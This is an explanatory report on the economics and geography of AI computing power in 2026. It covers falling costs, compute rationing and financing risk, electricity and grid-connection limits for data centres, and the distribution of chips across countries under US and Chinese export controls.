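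### Why cheaper AI can need more computing

Counting supply in tokens understates how much useful work the chips can do, because each task keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Elliot Stewart notes in the October 2026 edition of *The Epoch Brief* that no other transformative technology has become cheaper so fast. Researchers measure the decline by choosing a level of performance and tracking the price of models that reach it. *The Price of Progress* (2025), for example, uses archived price lists and tests of science, mathematics and programming.

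Better chips explain only a small part of the fall. Epoch AI found that computing performance per dollar of chips rose about 2.5-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, or 1.4-fold a year. That leaves a factor of about nine a year to be explained by smaller models that match older large ones, more efficient software and lower profit margins. Benchmark scores are also an imperfect measure of how well a model does real work, since a small model can match an older large one on a test and still be less reliable on a messy task.

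Whether more efficient software relieves the shortage depends on how many new tasks become worth doing. Suppose an insurer pays $1 for an AI agent to check a claim and finds this worthwhile for 1,000 large claims a day. Better software then cuts both the computing and the price per claim to a tenth. If 30,000 claims a day are worth checking at 10 cents, the insurer uses three times as much computing as before. If only 5,000 are, it uses half as much. Total computing rises when the number of tasks grows by a larger factor than the computing per task falls, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

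So far, total spending on AI has risen even as the price of any given capability has fallen. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that coding-agent use by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Neither figure isolates the effect of price, because the models were improving at the same time. Improvement also keeps costs up, because many buyers spend their savings on a better model instead of staying with last year's quality. In May, GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6.

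Basic use needs much less computing power. If five billion adults each received 2,000 tokens of chatbot answers a day from a model the size of Kimi K2.6, they would need about 116 million tokens a second. That is less than 1% of what the Blackwell chips of 2025 could generate with short requests, and it would be only a few per cent even if everyone asked at the busiest time of day. A shortage of computing power therefore doesn't explain why four-fifths of working-age people don't use a chatbot, though it could limit how much work the other fifth hands to agents.

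### Who goes without

Computing power was already scarce in 2026, but not severely so. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen about 30% by May. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for chips as exceeding supply. A 30% rise is significant for a business with thin margins, but it is small compared with the shortfall that years of tenfold demand growth would create.

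The shortage has affected Anthropic most visibly. Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth* quotes press reports in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said growth had overwhelmed it and increased its need for computing power. Anthropic reduced customers' quotas during peak hours and offered incentives to work at other times. Shifting demand in this way makes technical sense because a rack that is half used at night costs almost as much as a fully used one. Anthropic also agreed to rent all of its competitor xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, and part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. That was more than it had spent on all its computing in 2025.

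AI companies have also rationed computing power by price, mostly by offering heavy users more for $200 a month while keeping standard subscriptions at about $20. The heaviest users on cheaper plans reach a limit first, particularly people running agents during working hours. Someone asking short questions may notice nothing, or may get answers from a smaller model. Emberson and Sevilla expect this pattern to continue, with the largest models used for work that justifies their price, such as coding. The small models would soon match today's best because efficiency improves so quickly.

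Smaller companies are in a weaker position than individuals. The largest developers reserve capacity years ahead, and the headline of The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* indicates the scale. A start-up or university that rents chips by the hour has to pay the market price for whatever capacity is left. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. Everyone else would have more computing power than before, but a rapidly shrinking share of the world's total.

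### Building on borrowed money

Continued growth in supply depends on finance as much as on factories and electricity. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft forecast capital spending of about $650 billion for 2026, 60% more than the year before, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 pushes the envelope*. Epoch AI found that spending by the largest cloud companies had already quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. It expected all AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, and noted that such spending was consuming most of the big cloud companies' operating profits.

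A company that has committed most of its profits must borrow or sell shares to build faster. The Information reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, secured a $30 billion loan in September 2026 as its AI investments grew. Financing can also be circular, such as when a cloud company invests in an AI developer that uses the money to rent the cloud company's data centres. Both businesses then appear to be growing even though the money hasn't come from anyone who uses AI.

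Lenders eventually have to be repaid from customer revenue. If investors want an 8% return on $1 trillion of equipment that lasts five years, the equipment has to earn about $250 billion a year, before the cost of electricity and staff. Spread across the roughly one billion working-age people who use generative AI, that is about $250 each, or $21 a month. This is slightly more than a standard subscription, and most users pay nothing. The $1 trillion covers only one year's construction, so a second year at the same rate would double the revenue needed. Some of the chips generate revenue by improving advertisements, but much of the rest has to come from firms that use AI intensively.

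Builders have to commit long before they know whether those firms will pay. A company that orders capacity two years ahead and expects revenue to triple each year builds for nine times its present sales. If revenue only doubles each year, sales grow fourfold, and the company has to pay for more than twice the capacity its customers need. Epoch AI considers it natural to expect such a slowdown as AI companies grow, from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50% and eventually to 20% or 30%. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the $517 billion in its deals would last about 13 years, so deals on that scale make sense only if its sales multiply.

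If investors lost confidence in that growth, borrowing would cost more and companies would postpone new sites. Existing data centres would keep running, and computing might become cheaper for a while as their owners competed for customers. As with memory factories, the shortage would come later, because data centres that companies don't finance in 2027 or 2028 can't operate in 2030.

Slow adoption can therefore cause a computing shortage as well as prevent one. If organisations take until 2029 to find work for large numbers of agents, lenders may stop funding new computing capacity by 2027, leaving too few chips when firms are ready to use them. Rapid adoption would sustain funding but bring forward the date when demand exceeds supply. Adoption will more likely fall between the two, with computing power for agents scarce through 2027 and later supply depending heavily on how much businesses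 are paying for AI by then.

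## Can data centres get electricity in time?

Electricity will probably delay many data centres before 2030 and push others to different places, but the world has enough electricity overall. Data centres used slightly more than 1.5% of it in 2025. Getting a very large supply to one site within a year or two is difficult because the power lines, transformers and turbines it needs take several years.

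### How much electricity data centres will use

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over time. Developers describe a data centre by its power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW), while forecasters count the energy that all data centres use in a year, in terawatt-hours (TWh). A data centre that constantly draws 1 GW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, uses 8.76 TWh over the 8,760 hours in a year.

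The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes the most widely cited projections. Its *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (IEA, 2026) projects that electricity use by all data centres, including those that do no AI work, will rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average load of 55 GW in 2025 and 108 GW in 2030. Peak load is higher, because data centres rarely run at full capacity. If they average 70% of their maximum, as the agency assumes in one of its cost examples, they will need about 155 GW at peak in 2030.

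The agency separately forecasts world electricity demand of 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres would use 2.8% of that, consistent with the agency's own figure of about 3%.

The projection assumes that growth slows. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while reaching 950 TWh requires growth of only 14% a year. The slowdown is much sharper for AI-focused data centres. Their use grew by 50% in 2025, but the IEA expects it to grow by roughly 25% a year until 2030, tripling to about 465 TWh. The agency starts from the number of AI servers that manufacturers expect to ship, so its figures already reflect the memory shortage. It reports that production of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027, which is close to the rate its projection requires.

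In 2025, the IEA's highest scenario had data centres' electricity consumption tripling between 2024 and 2030, to roughly 1,250 TWh. The agency now thinks shortages of chips and grid equipment make such rapid growth less likely before 2030, but that consumption could grow faster than expected afterwards. It has a short record of forecasting data centre demand, though growth in 2025 matched its projection.

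The agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, gives little reason to change these figures. Evans (2026), writing for the climate website Carbon Brief, reports that the Outlook's main scenarios barely changed from the previous year's despite the energy crisis in the Middle East. This is only indirect evidence, because the scenarios cover all energy use, of which data centres are a small part.

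### Why a small global share can be a severe local limit

Data centres cluster because companies want fibre-optic lines, reliable power, skilled staff and customers nearby. The IEA defines a cluster as a group of data centres within 100 km of one another that total at least 500 MW, and finds that clusters hold about 60% of the world's capacity. In the states and cities that host clusters, data centres use as much as 20% to 30% of all electricity. About 65% of the capacity under construction is in existing clusters, so it will add to the load on grids that already serve many data centres.

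Suppose a city's grid can deliver 3 GW and demand peaks at 2.7 GW. A 1 GW data centre would add less than 0.05% to the world's electricity use but would need more than three times the city's spare capacity. The agency tracked 21 very large AI data centres in the United States, with planned capacities from 600 MW to 5 GW. Nineteen are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people, and many will use far more power than that city. The 21 sites' combined capacity tripled in 18 months to more than 6 GW.

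A data centre takes one to two years to build. Most of what it needs from the power system takes longer.

| What a site may need | Typical wait | Why it takes so long |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers, which change the voltage | 2–3 years | Factories build large ones to order, and lack skilled workers and the special steel for the cores |
| Gas turbines | 3–5 years or more | A few companies make most of them, and orders far exceed their output |
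| Grid connection | 5–10 years in many places | The grid operator must study each request and often has to reinforce the network first |
| New transmission line | 4–8 years in advanced economies | The builder needs permits and land along the whole route |

The range for transmission lines comes from the agency's 2025 report, *Energy and AI*. A developer can order a transformer while waiting for a connection, so the waits overlap. But a site that has its building, chips and transformer still can't open without a power line to it.

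Gas turbines are in short supply, and data centres are only part of the cause. US customers ordered about 54 GW of turbines in 2025, a little over 40% of the world total. That puts worldwide orders at roughly 130 GW, more than twice what the leading manufacturers can make in a year (50 to 60 GW). The IEA traced only about 10% of the US orders directly to data centres. Many of the rest came from utilities preparing for growth in overall electricity demand, and some buyers ordered early because they feared an even longer wait.

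By July 2026 the American manufacturer GE Vernova had a gas turbine backlog of 116 GW and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Germany's Siemens Energy had nearly 70 GW on order in August and quoted waits of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). These two backlogs alone equal more than three years of the whole industry's output.

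Manufacturers are starting to increase supply. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer production by 50% by 2030. The large turbine makers are expanding too, and Italy's Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Still, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (Penrod, 2026) reports that Siemens Energy expects high demand to last well into the next decade. The company's executives have an interest in saying so, but with so many orders already placed, a buyer without a reservation has little chance of getting a large turbine running before 2030.

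### How connection queues work, and why they fill

A developer that wants grid power applies to the company that runs the local network. Engineers there simulate how the new load would affect nearby lines and substations, decide what they would have to reinforce, and work out the cost. They usually take requests in order, and each study assumes that the earlier projects will go ahead. If one of those projects drops out, the engineers may have to redo the studies for the projects after it.

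Requests for electricity from large users to ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to 130 GW in April 2025 and more than 230 GW by January 2026. Texas's record demand is 85 GW. Data centres account for about 160 GW of the requests, according to the IEA. That is slightly more than the agency projects all the world's data centres will need at peak in 2030, so most of these projects will never open.

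Britain and Canada have similar queues. About 140 proposed British data centres could need 50 GW between them, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. In Alberta, data centres requested 16 GW, also more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily capped new connections at 1.2 GW.

Applying for a grid connection costs little compared with the value of a place near the front of the queue. Suppose a developer wants one 300 MW site and can't tell which of five networks will connect it soonest. It has good reason to apply to all five, and the operators then receive requests for 1,500 MW when the developer wants only 300 MW. Four of the five connection studies are wasted, which makes everyone wait longer and gives the next developer more reason to apply in several places. Some applicants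 have no customer and hope to sell the site once it has a connection. Even serious developers often ask for more power than they will need at first, because they fill their buildings with servers gradually.

Many grid operators now require larger deposits and evidence that a project is ready, or connect whichever project is ready first. These reforms should speed up the studies and show planners how much demand is real, but they can't create capacity. Even if four-fifths of the Texas requests disappeared, the remaining 46 GW would still be more than half the state's record demand.

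### Generating power on site

Developers can avoid the queue by generating their own power, usually from gas, but this is hard to make reliable enough. Data centres typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes a year without it. A gas turbine is available only 85% to 95% of the time because of breakdowns and maintenance.

Ten 100 MW turbines could in principle power a 1 GW data centre. But if each is available 95% of the time and they fail independently, all ten will be available only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so the developer has to buy spares.

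| 100 MW turbines | Total capacity | Time each year with less than 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 GW | 146 days |
| 12 | 1.2 GW | 7 days |
| 14 | 1.4 GW | 4 hours |
| 16 | 1.6 GW | 3 minutes |

This simple calculation agrees with the IEA's finding that a 1 GW data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, or 30% to 70% more than its load. If the turbines are available 85% of the time instead of 95%, the necessary capacity rises by another 25% to 45%. Smaller turbines reduce the capacity needed, because each failure takes out less power. Spare turbines don't help if the gas pipeline fails, so a cautious developer also needs stored fuel or diesel generators.

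The spares make onsite power expensive. Assuming turbines are available 85% of the time, the agency puts the cost in the United States at $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, while large industrial users in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. A 1 GW data centre running at 70% of its maximum uses about 6.1 million megawatt-hours a year, so paying $140 more for each adds roughly $860 million a year. The data centre costs $40 billion to $50 billion. Recovering that over five years takes $8 billion to $10 billion a year, about ten times the extra cost of power. A developer that can open even a few months sooner may therefore come out ahead.

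Onsite gas may not be faster, though, because it depends on the same scarce turbines. The IEA counts over 100 GW of such projects worldwide, nearly all in the United States. In June, IEA analyst Kauf (2026) put the US total at only 47 GW in *Key questions on energy and AI*, presumably because she counted fewer tentative projects. Satellite images of 50 GW of projects, taken in February 2026, showed no construction on 75% of the capacity, and only about 5% was complete.

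The agency expects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas generation to supply data centres by 2030. After allowing for spare generators, that could serve 9 to 21 GW of load, or between an eighth and a quarter of the growth in peak demand that the agency's projection implies. Most new data centres will therefore still need the grid.

### Batteries, flexible connections and other ways round

Batteries make AI data centres easier to supply with electricity, although they generate none. Thousands of chips working on one task start and stop calculating together, so their power use can jump suddenly. New Power's *Data centres need batteries, UPS and capacitors to stop load swings* cites a group of servers whose load rose from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second, far too fast for a turbine or diesel generator to follow. A battery can absorb such jumps before they disturb the grid. The IEA expects data centres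 to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030.

Batteries also help with flexible connections, under which a data centre gets power sooner because its operator agrees to cut its load when the grid is full. Suppose a local grid can carry 10 GW, and its other customers need more than 9 GW for only 50 hours a year, with a peak of 9.6 GW. A 1 GW data centre that needs full power at all times has to wait for a new line. If its operator agrees to draw up to 0.6 GW less during those 50 hours, it can connect without one. This reduces the electricity it can draw from the grid by at most 30 gigawatt-hours a year, or about 0.3%. With a large battery or backup generators, it may not have to slow its chips during those hours.

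Flexible connections look like the most useful workaround before 2030, because they need neither a large turbine nor a transmission line. They work only where the grid is full for just a small part of the year. By the third or fourth gigawatt of data centres, the grid in this example could be full for thousands of hours a year, which would make flexibility very expensive. Grid operators also have to be sure that a data centre will cut its load when asked.

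Nuclear contracts will add much less power by 2030. Data-centre companies had agreements linked to 45 GW of small modular reactors by the end of 2025, up from 25 GW a year earlier, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. These are compact reactors that manufacturers hope to build largely in factories. The first are not due to start until around 2030, and some of the agreements are conditional. Other contracts are for existing reactors. Amazon's deal for up to 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania adds no new power to the grid. Microsoft's contract for 835 MW from Three Mile Island would add power, because the owner is restarting a closed reactor there and aims to have it running in 2027.

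Developers can also move to places with spare power. Companies can train a model almost anywhere, and sending a chat request 1,000 km away delays the answer by only about a hundredth of a second. Some developers are already moving: most of the planned growth in Texas will form new clusters, some of them far from cities and close to sources of energy. In northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster, nearly all planned projects are in or beside it. Cheap, available power attracts developers, but it has not yet outweighed access to fibre, staff and suppliers.

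### The United States, China, Europe and the Gulf

The United States has about half the world's data-centre capacity, and its largest AI sites have grown very fast, but its power system has grown slowly. IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* projects that American electricity use will rise by close to 2% a year until 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade. On a total of about 4,300 TWh, that is about 85 TWh more each year. If the country gets half of the world's projected data-centre growth, data centres will account for more than half of that increase. Local opposition, including votes against data centres, can also block sites that have power.

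China's electricity demand was on course to grow by 5.5% in 2026, according to the IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026*. China uses more than a third of the world's electricity, so that growth comes to over 500 TWh, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. Because China expands its power system on this scale every year, it can supply new data centres fairly easily, though much of their electricity will come from coal. Chips are a tighter limit there than electricity. Chinese officials have also warned against building too many data centres, and developers have recently cancelled many projects.

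In the European Union, grid connections seem scarcer than electricity. The Union's power stations met higher demand in 2021 than they do today, and the IEA does not expect demand to return to that level before 2028. Planned projects would add 2.3 times the Union's present data-centre capacity, and the European Commission wants to triple capacity in five to seven years. That target looks optimistic because connections take five years or more in many places. Europe also has less scope to bypass the grid, because reliable onsite gas power costs $190 to $300 per megawatt-hour there, compared with the $150 that industrial users pay on average.

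The Gulf states have cheap gas, plenty of land and governments that can prioritise favoured projects. The Middle East has almost 10 GW of data centres planned. The gigawatt-scale projects alone would have about ten times the region's existing capacity, but most are at a very early stage, and cancelling even one would change the outlook considerably. On power supply alone, China is probably best placed to build quickly, but the United States is adding the most AI capacity. The Gulf could grow fastest relative to its current size if its projects survive the present conflict.

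### The conflict in the Middle East

The war that began in February 2026 damaged gas facilities in Qatar and partly closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Gulf countries ship much of their oil and gas. Gas prices in Asia and Europe reached their highest since the crisis of 2022 and 2023, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026).

A gas turbine that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity needs about 8.5 million British thermal units (MBtu) of gas per megawatt-hour. Each extra dollar per MBtu therefore adds about $8.50 to the cost of a megawatt-hour. If European gas rose to $17 per MBtu, from its 2025 average of about $12, onsite power would cost about $43 more per megawatt-hour. American data centres run mainly on domestic gas, which the IEA prices at around $4 per MBtu in its example, so the conflict has widened their cost advantage.

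It has also made the Gulf a riskier place to build. The agency notes that data centres have become targets in conflict zones, and some of the largest under construction cost $20 billion to $50 billion each. A developer might accept that risk for cheap and early power, but lenders and insurers will want to charge for the risk. Chip supplies are also at risk. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling and cannot easily replace. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea turned to stocks and other suppliers, but a long interruption could slow chip production, which would affect even data centres with ample electricity.

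### Will power lower the total or move it?

If AI computing power grows by a factor of 9 to 20 between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, as chip supply suggests, its electricity use will grow much less. Leading AI chips have been doing 30% to 40% more calculations per watt each year. At that rate, the electricity needed per calculation falls by a factor of 2.9 to 3.8 over four years. A 9-fold increase in computing power would then take 2.3 to 3.2 times as much electricity, and a 20-fold increase would take 5.2 to 7 times as much.

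The IEA projects that electricity use by AI data centres will grow by a factor of about 2.4 in four years. That is just about enough for the lower figure for computing power, but less than half of what the higher one requires. The projection is a forecast of use, and grids might be able to supply more. But to reach the higher figure, AI's electricity use would have to grow by 50% to 60% every year until 2030, at least as fast as in 2025 and from a much larger base.

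Power is also likely to matter more after 2027 than it does now, because new memory factories should begin to ease the chip shortage in 2028. But a developer that joins a five-year connection queue at the end of 2026 will get power at the end of 2031, and one that reserves a GE Vernova turbine may wait just as long. Flexible connections and smaller generators can shorten the wait for some sites, but probably not for enough of them to keep up with chip production if it grows quickly.

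Delays would lower the 2030 total even if every data centre eventually opened. If AI capacity would otherwise grow by 25% a year and half of it runs a year late, the total at the end of 2030 is 10% lower. With growth of 50% a year, it is 17% lower. A loss of this size seems more likely than a halt. It is also small compared with the uncertainty about chips, whose annual output in 2030 could vary by a factor of eight. Delays should affect where capacity is built more than how much is built, because a developer that can't get power in Virginia or Frankfurt can often build in Texas instead.

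## Which countries get the computing power?

The United States has received almost three-quarters of the AI computing power installed since 2022, and China about a tenth. People in other countries can still use AI, because someone in Nairobi can use a model running in Virginia. Local computing power matters more to governments, banks and hospitals that want control of their data, and to anyone who needs a secure supply when capacity runs short.

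### Where the chips are

Companies rarely publish where they install their chips, so researchers have to infer it. In the newest estimate, published in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz combined customs records with data on domestic production. They found that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so those countries would have about 3 million. Google alone would have more than 4 million if it holds a quarter of the total, as Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy report in *The Compute Coalition* (2026).

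Customs records can miss undeclared re-exports of chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the gap as a sign of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of the country's total.

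An older method listed every known cluster of AI chips. Using it, Epoch AI put the American share of the world's computing power in May 2025 at about three-quarters and China's at 15%. The list covered only 10–20% of the world total, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The two methods have different weaknesses but give nearly the same American share, so that figure is fairly reliable. China's share is less certain, and the drop from 15% to 10% may be entirely due to the change of method.

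The European Union has less than 5% of the world's AI computing power. For poorer regions, data centres' electricity use gives a rough idea of their share. *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reproduces IEA figures in which Africa used about 0.3% of the world's data-centre electricity in 2024 and Central and South America about 0.4%. The IEA expects both regions to roughly double their use by 2030, with the world total growing slightly faster. These figures cover all data centres, and the regions' share of AI chips is probably lower. India's public programme offers about 38,000 chips. Even if each were as powerful as an H100, they would provide about 0.2% of the world's AI computing power.

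### Why speed decides the location

Phillips-Robins and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, modelled the lifetime value of the same 100 MW data centre in ten countries. In the United States it would be worth about $10 billion. Opening a year late would reduce that value by $550 million, compared with $441 million if electricity prices doubled. The chips cost much the same everywhere and make up most of the investment, so cheap land and labour help little.

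By one estimate, a typical project takes 22 months from approval to operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. The Emirates and the United States therefore rank highest, and India ranks fifth. India would rise to second if it built a year faster. A long war in the Gulf would drop the Emirates to sixth, though only 7.8% behind the United States. Because the margins are so narrow, governments that shorten their queues could attract a good deal of capacity before 2030.

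The model includes no African or Latin American country. Aykut and colleagues find that investors look for reliable electricity, fibre links, finance and predictable regulation, and many poorer countries lack several of these. Data-centre investment in low- and middle-income countries was a little over $25 billion in 2026, including planned projects, while companies and governments are spending almost $1 trillion worldwide on AI data centres this year. The $25 billion probably misses some projects, particularly in China, but missing projects can't explain such a wide gap.

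### What a user in Nairobi gets from a model abroad

A country doesn't need its own chips to adopt AI widely. South Korea has no publicly known large concentration of AI chips in operation, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, yet Microsoft estimates that a larger share of working-age people use AI there than in the United States.

Remote access is also cheap. The user's country doesn't have to build anything, and the provider can fill its racks with requests from many time zones, which lowers the cost of each answer. Basic use takes few chips. If Africa's roughly 800 million adults each received 2,000 tokens of chatbot answers a day, they would need about 18.5 million tokens a second on average. Epoch AI estimated that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips can produce 400,000 tokens a second, so a single large American site could meet this demand with 46 racks, or perhaps 140 to cope with the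 busiest hours.

The delay caused by distance is small enough for most purposes. A 10,000 km cable route to a European data centre adds about a tenth of a second to each exchange, so an agent that consults a distant model 200 times during an hour's work loses 20 seconds. The delay matters more in live speech, because people usually leave only about a fifth of a second between turns in conversation. A vehicle or factory machine that has to react within a few hundredths of a second needs a model on board or in the same building. For such a machine, a national data centre in the capital may be no more useful than one abroad.

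Remote access gives a country much less control. Some governments require health, tax or military records to stay within their borders, which rules out using a foreign data centre for them. Storing data at home doesn't necessarily give a country full legal control over it, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when they store it abroad. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a local data centre will often have an American owner.

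Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) separates activities on a country's territory from those of companies headquartered there. Swiss companies, for example, hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Switzerland hosts only one. Hosting an activity, or being home to the company that runs it, does not by itself mean that a government controls it.

When computing power is scarce, providers ration it by price and favour customers with long contracts, few of whom are in developing economies. A data centre in Kenya doesn't help Kenyan users if its owner can sell the capacity to a higher bidder in London. A government can make its supply more secure by reserving capacity under contract, at home or abroad, but capacity abroad still depends on undersea cables and the host country's laws. Hospitals, emergency services and power grids that must keep working when a cable fails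 need at least some computers within the country.

### What the United States allows its chip companies to sell

American companies design nearly all leading AI chips, so American export rules affect every country's supply. The United States began restricting sales to China in October 2022. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the researcher Lennart Heim explains that the United States extended the controls in 2023 to more countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

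In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. The top tier consisted of eighteen close allies, which could buy AI chips almost freely. Most other countries faced a national cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents over three years, with higher limits for approved companies. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo were in the bottom tier and could buy almost nothing. SemiAnalysis expected the caps to hurt data-centre projects in Malaysia, India, Brazil and the Middle East. But it thought total chip sales might hardly change, because the large American cloud companies could install the chips instead, at home or overseas.

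The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In December it decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and a January 2026 regulation let officials approve them case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this could permit exports of up to a million chips, which would increase China's computing power by about half.

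The rules now in force date from 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets them out. They formally repeal most of the Diffusion Rule and make two main changes for other countries:

- Sellers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Earlier licence requirements for other groups of countries, including the Gulf states, also return. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt in the five named countries, as long as the seller reports the sale.
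- Sellers need a licence anywhere in the world if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance. An H100 counts for about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach it.

The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule says it is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get round the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expects much closer scrutiny of sales to data centres that rent out their capacity. Such data centres have 90 days to obtain a licence if they already serve Chinese companies above the threshold.

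Under these rules, a shop or bank in São Paulo can still rent American chips or use an American model, but companies that build data centres face a burden. Microsoft can equip a site in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company has to apply for one and wait. The rule therefore tends to increase American ownership in those countries even if it doesn't reduce the number of chips there, much as SemiAnalysis expected of the 2025 rule. Brazil may lose more, because Chinese companies announced $41 billion of data-centre projects there in 2025, according to Aykut and colleagues. Any of those projects that need American chips now face both requirements.

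Countries that can't get American chips are unlikely to be able to buy many Chinese ones instead. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory.

### China's draft controls on models

China's strength abroad is in models, and its government has begun to control their export. It proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Under the draft, a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, for example by installing it in an Indonesian bank's data centre. The bank could still use the model through a website, app or programming interface without a permit. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source exports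 would get simplified licensing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

The draft would not change ordinary access to Chinese models, but it would make it harder to keep one under local control. The Chinese government says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. The draft's effect will depend largely on how officials use the licences.

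### India, Malaysia and Cassava

India subsidises computing power for its researchers and start-ups through the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years. Private companies supply the chips. By August 2026 they had made more than 38,000 chips available at about 65 rupees (roughly 70 US cents) an hour, according to *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026).

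Projects seem to need far less than the programme could supply. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government had approved 9.3 million subsidised chip-hours for 237 projects by August. Running 38,000 chips continuously would use that many hours in about ten days. The total may leave out the 20 proposals for building large Indian models, which the government counts separately, and approved hours don't measure actual use. The companies can also rent spare chips to others, and Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that the 14 companies that won the latest bids will probably do so. That should keep prices down by keeping the chips in use, but it also means that chips located in India aren't reserved for Indians.

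Sahdev objects that computing takes more than 40% of the mission's budget even though its price is falling. He would rather fund data in India's many languages, which no foreign company is likely to collect on the same scale. He is right that a given level of AI performance gets cheaper every year. But chip rental prices had risen by May 2026, so a subsidy helps a start-up that needs chips now. The low number of approved hours supports his view better, because it suggests that many projects lack something other than chips.

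Malaysia has relied on foreign investors and, with India and Brazil, is one of the three main destinations for data-centre investment in developing economies. Its investment office speeds up permits, and Singapore is just across the border. Foreign investment has brought in much more capacity than a public budget of India's size could buy. But foreign customers use much of it, and locally owned projects now depend on American licences.

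In 2025 Cassava Technologies, a private company that runs fibre networks and data centres across Africa, announced plans to install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and then 12,000 more in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria over three to four years. If all 15,000 arrive and each is as powerful as an H100, they will equal less than 0.1% of the world's present computing power. The calculation for Africa's adults implies that they could still handle a large part of the continent's basic chatbot use.

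Finding enough paying customers may be harder than getting the chips. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 a year to own and run. If customers use it 80% of the time, the owner has to charge $1.43 an hour to break even. At 20%, the break-even price is $5.71, and customers who can use a foreign data centre will do so. A small provider therefore needs a few large customers that must keep their data in the country, such as governments, banks and phone companies.

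### Open-weight models and the machines they need

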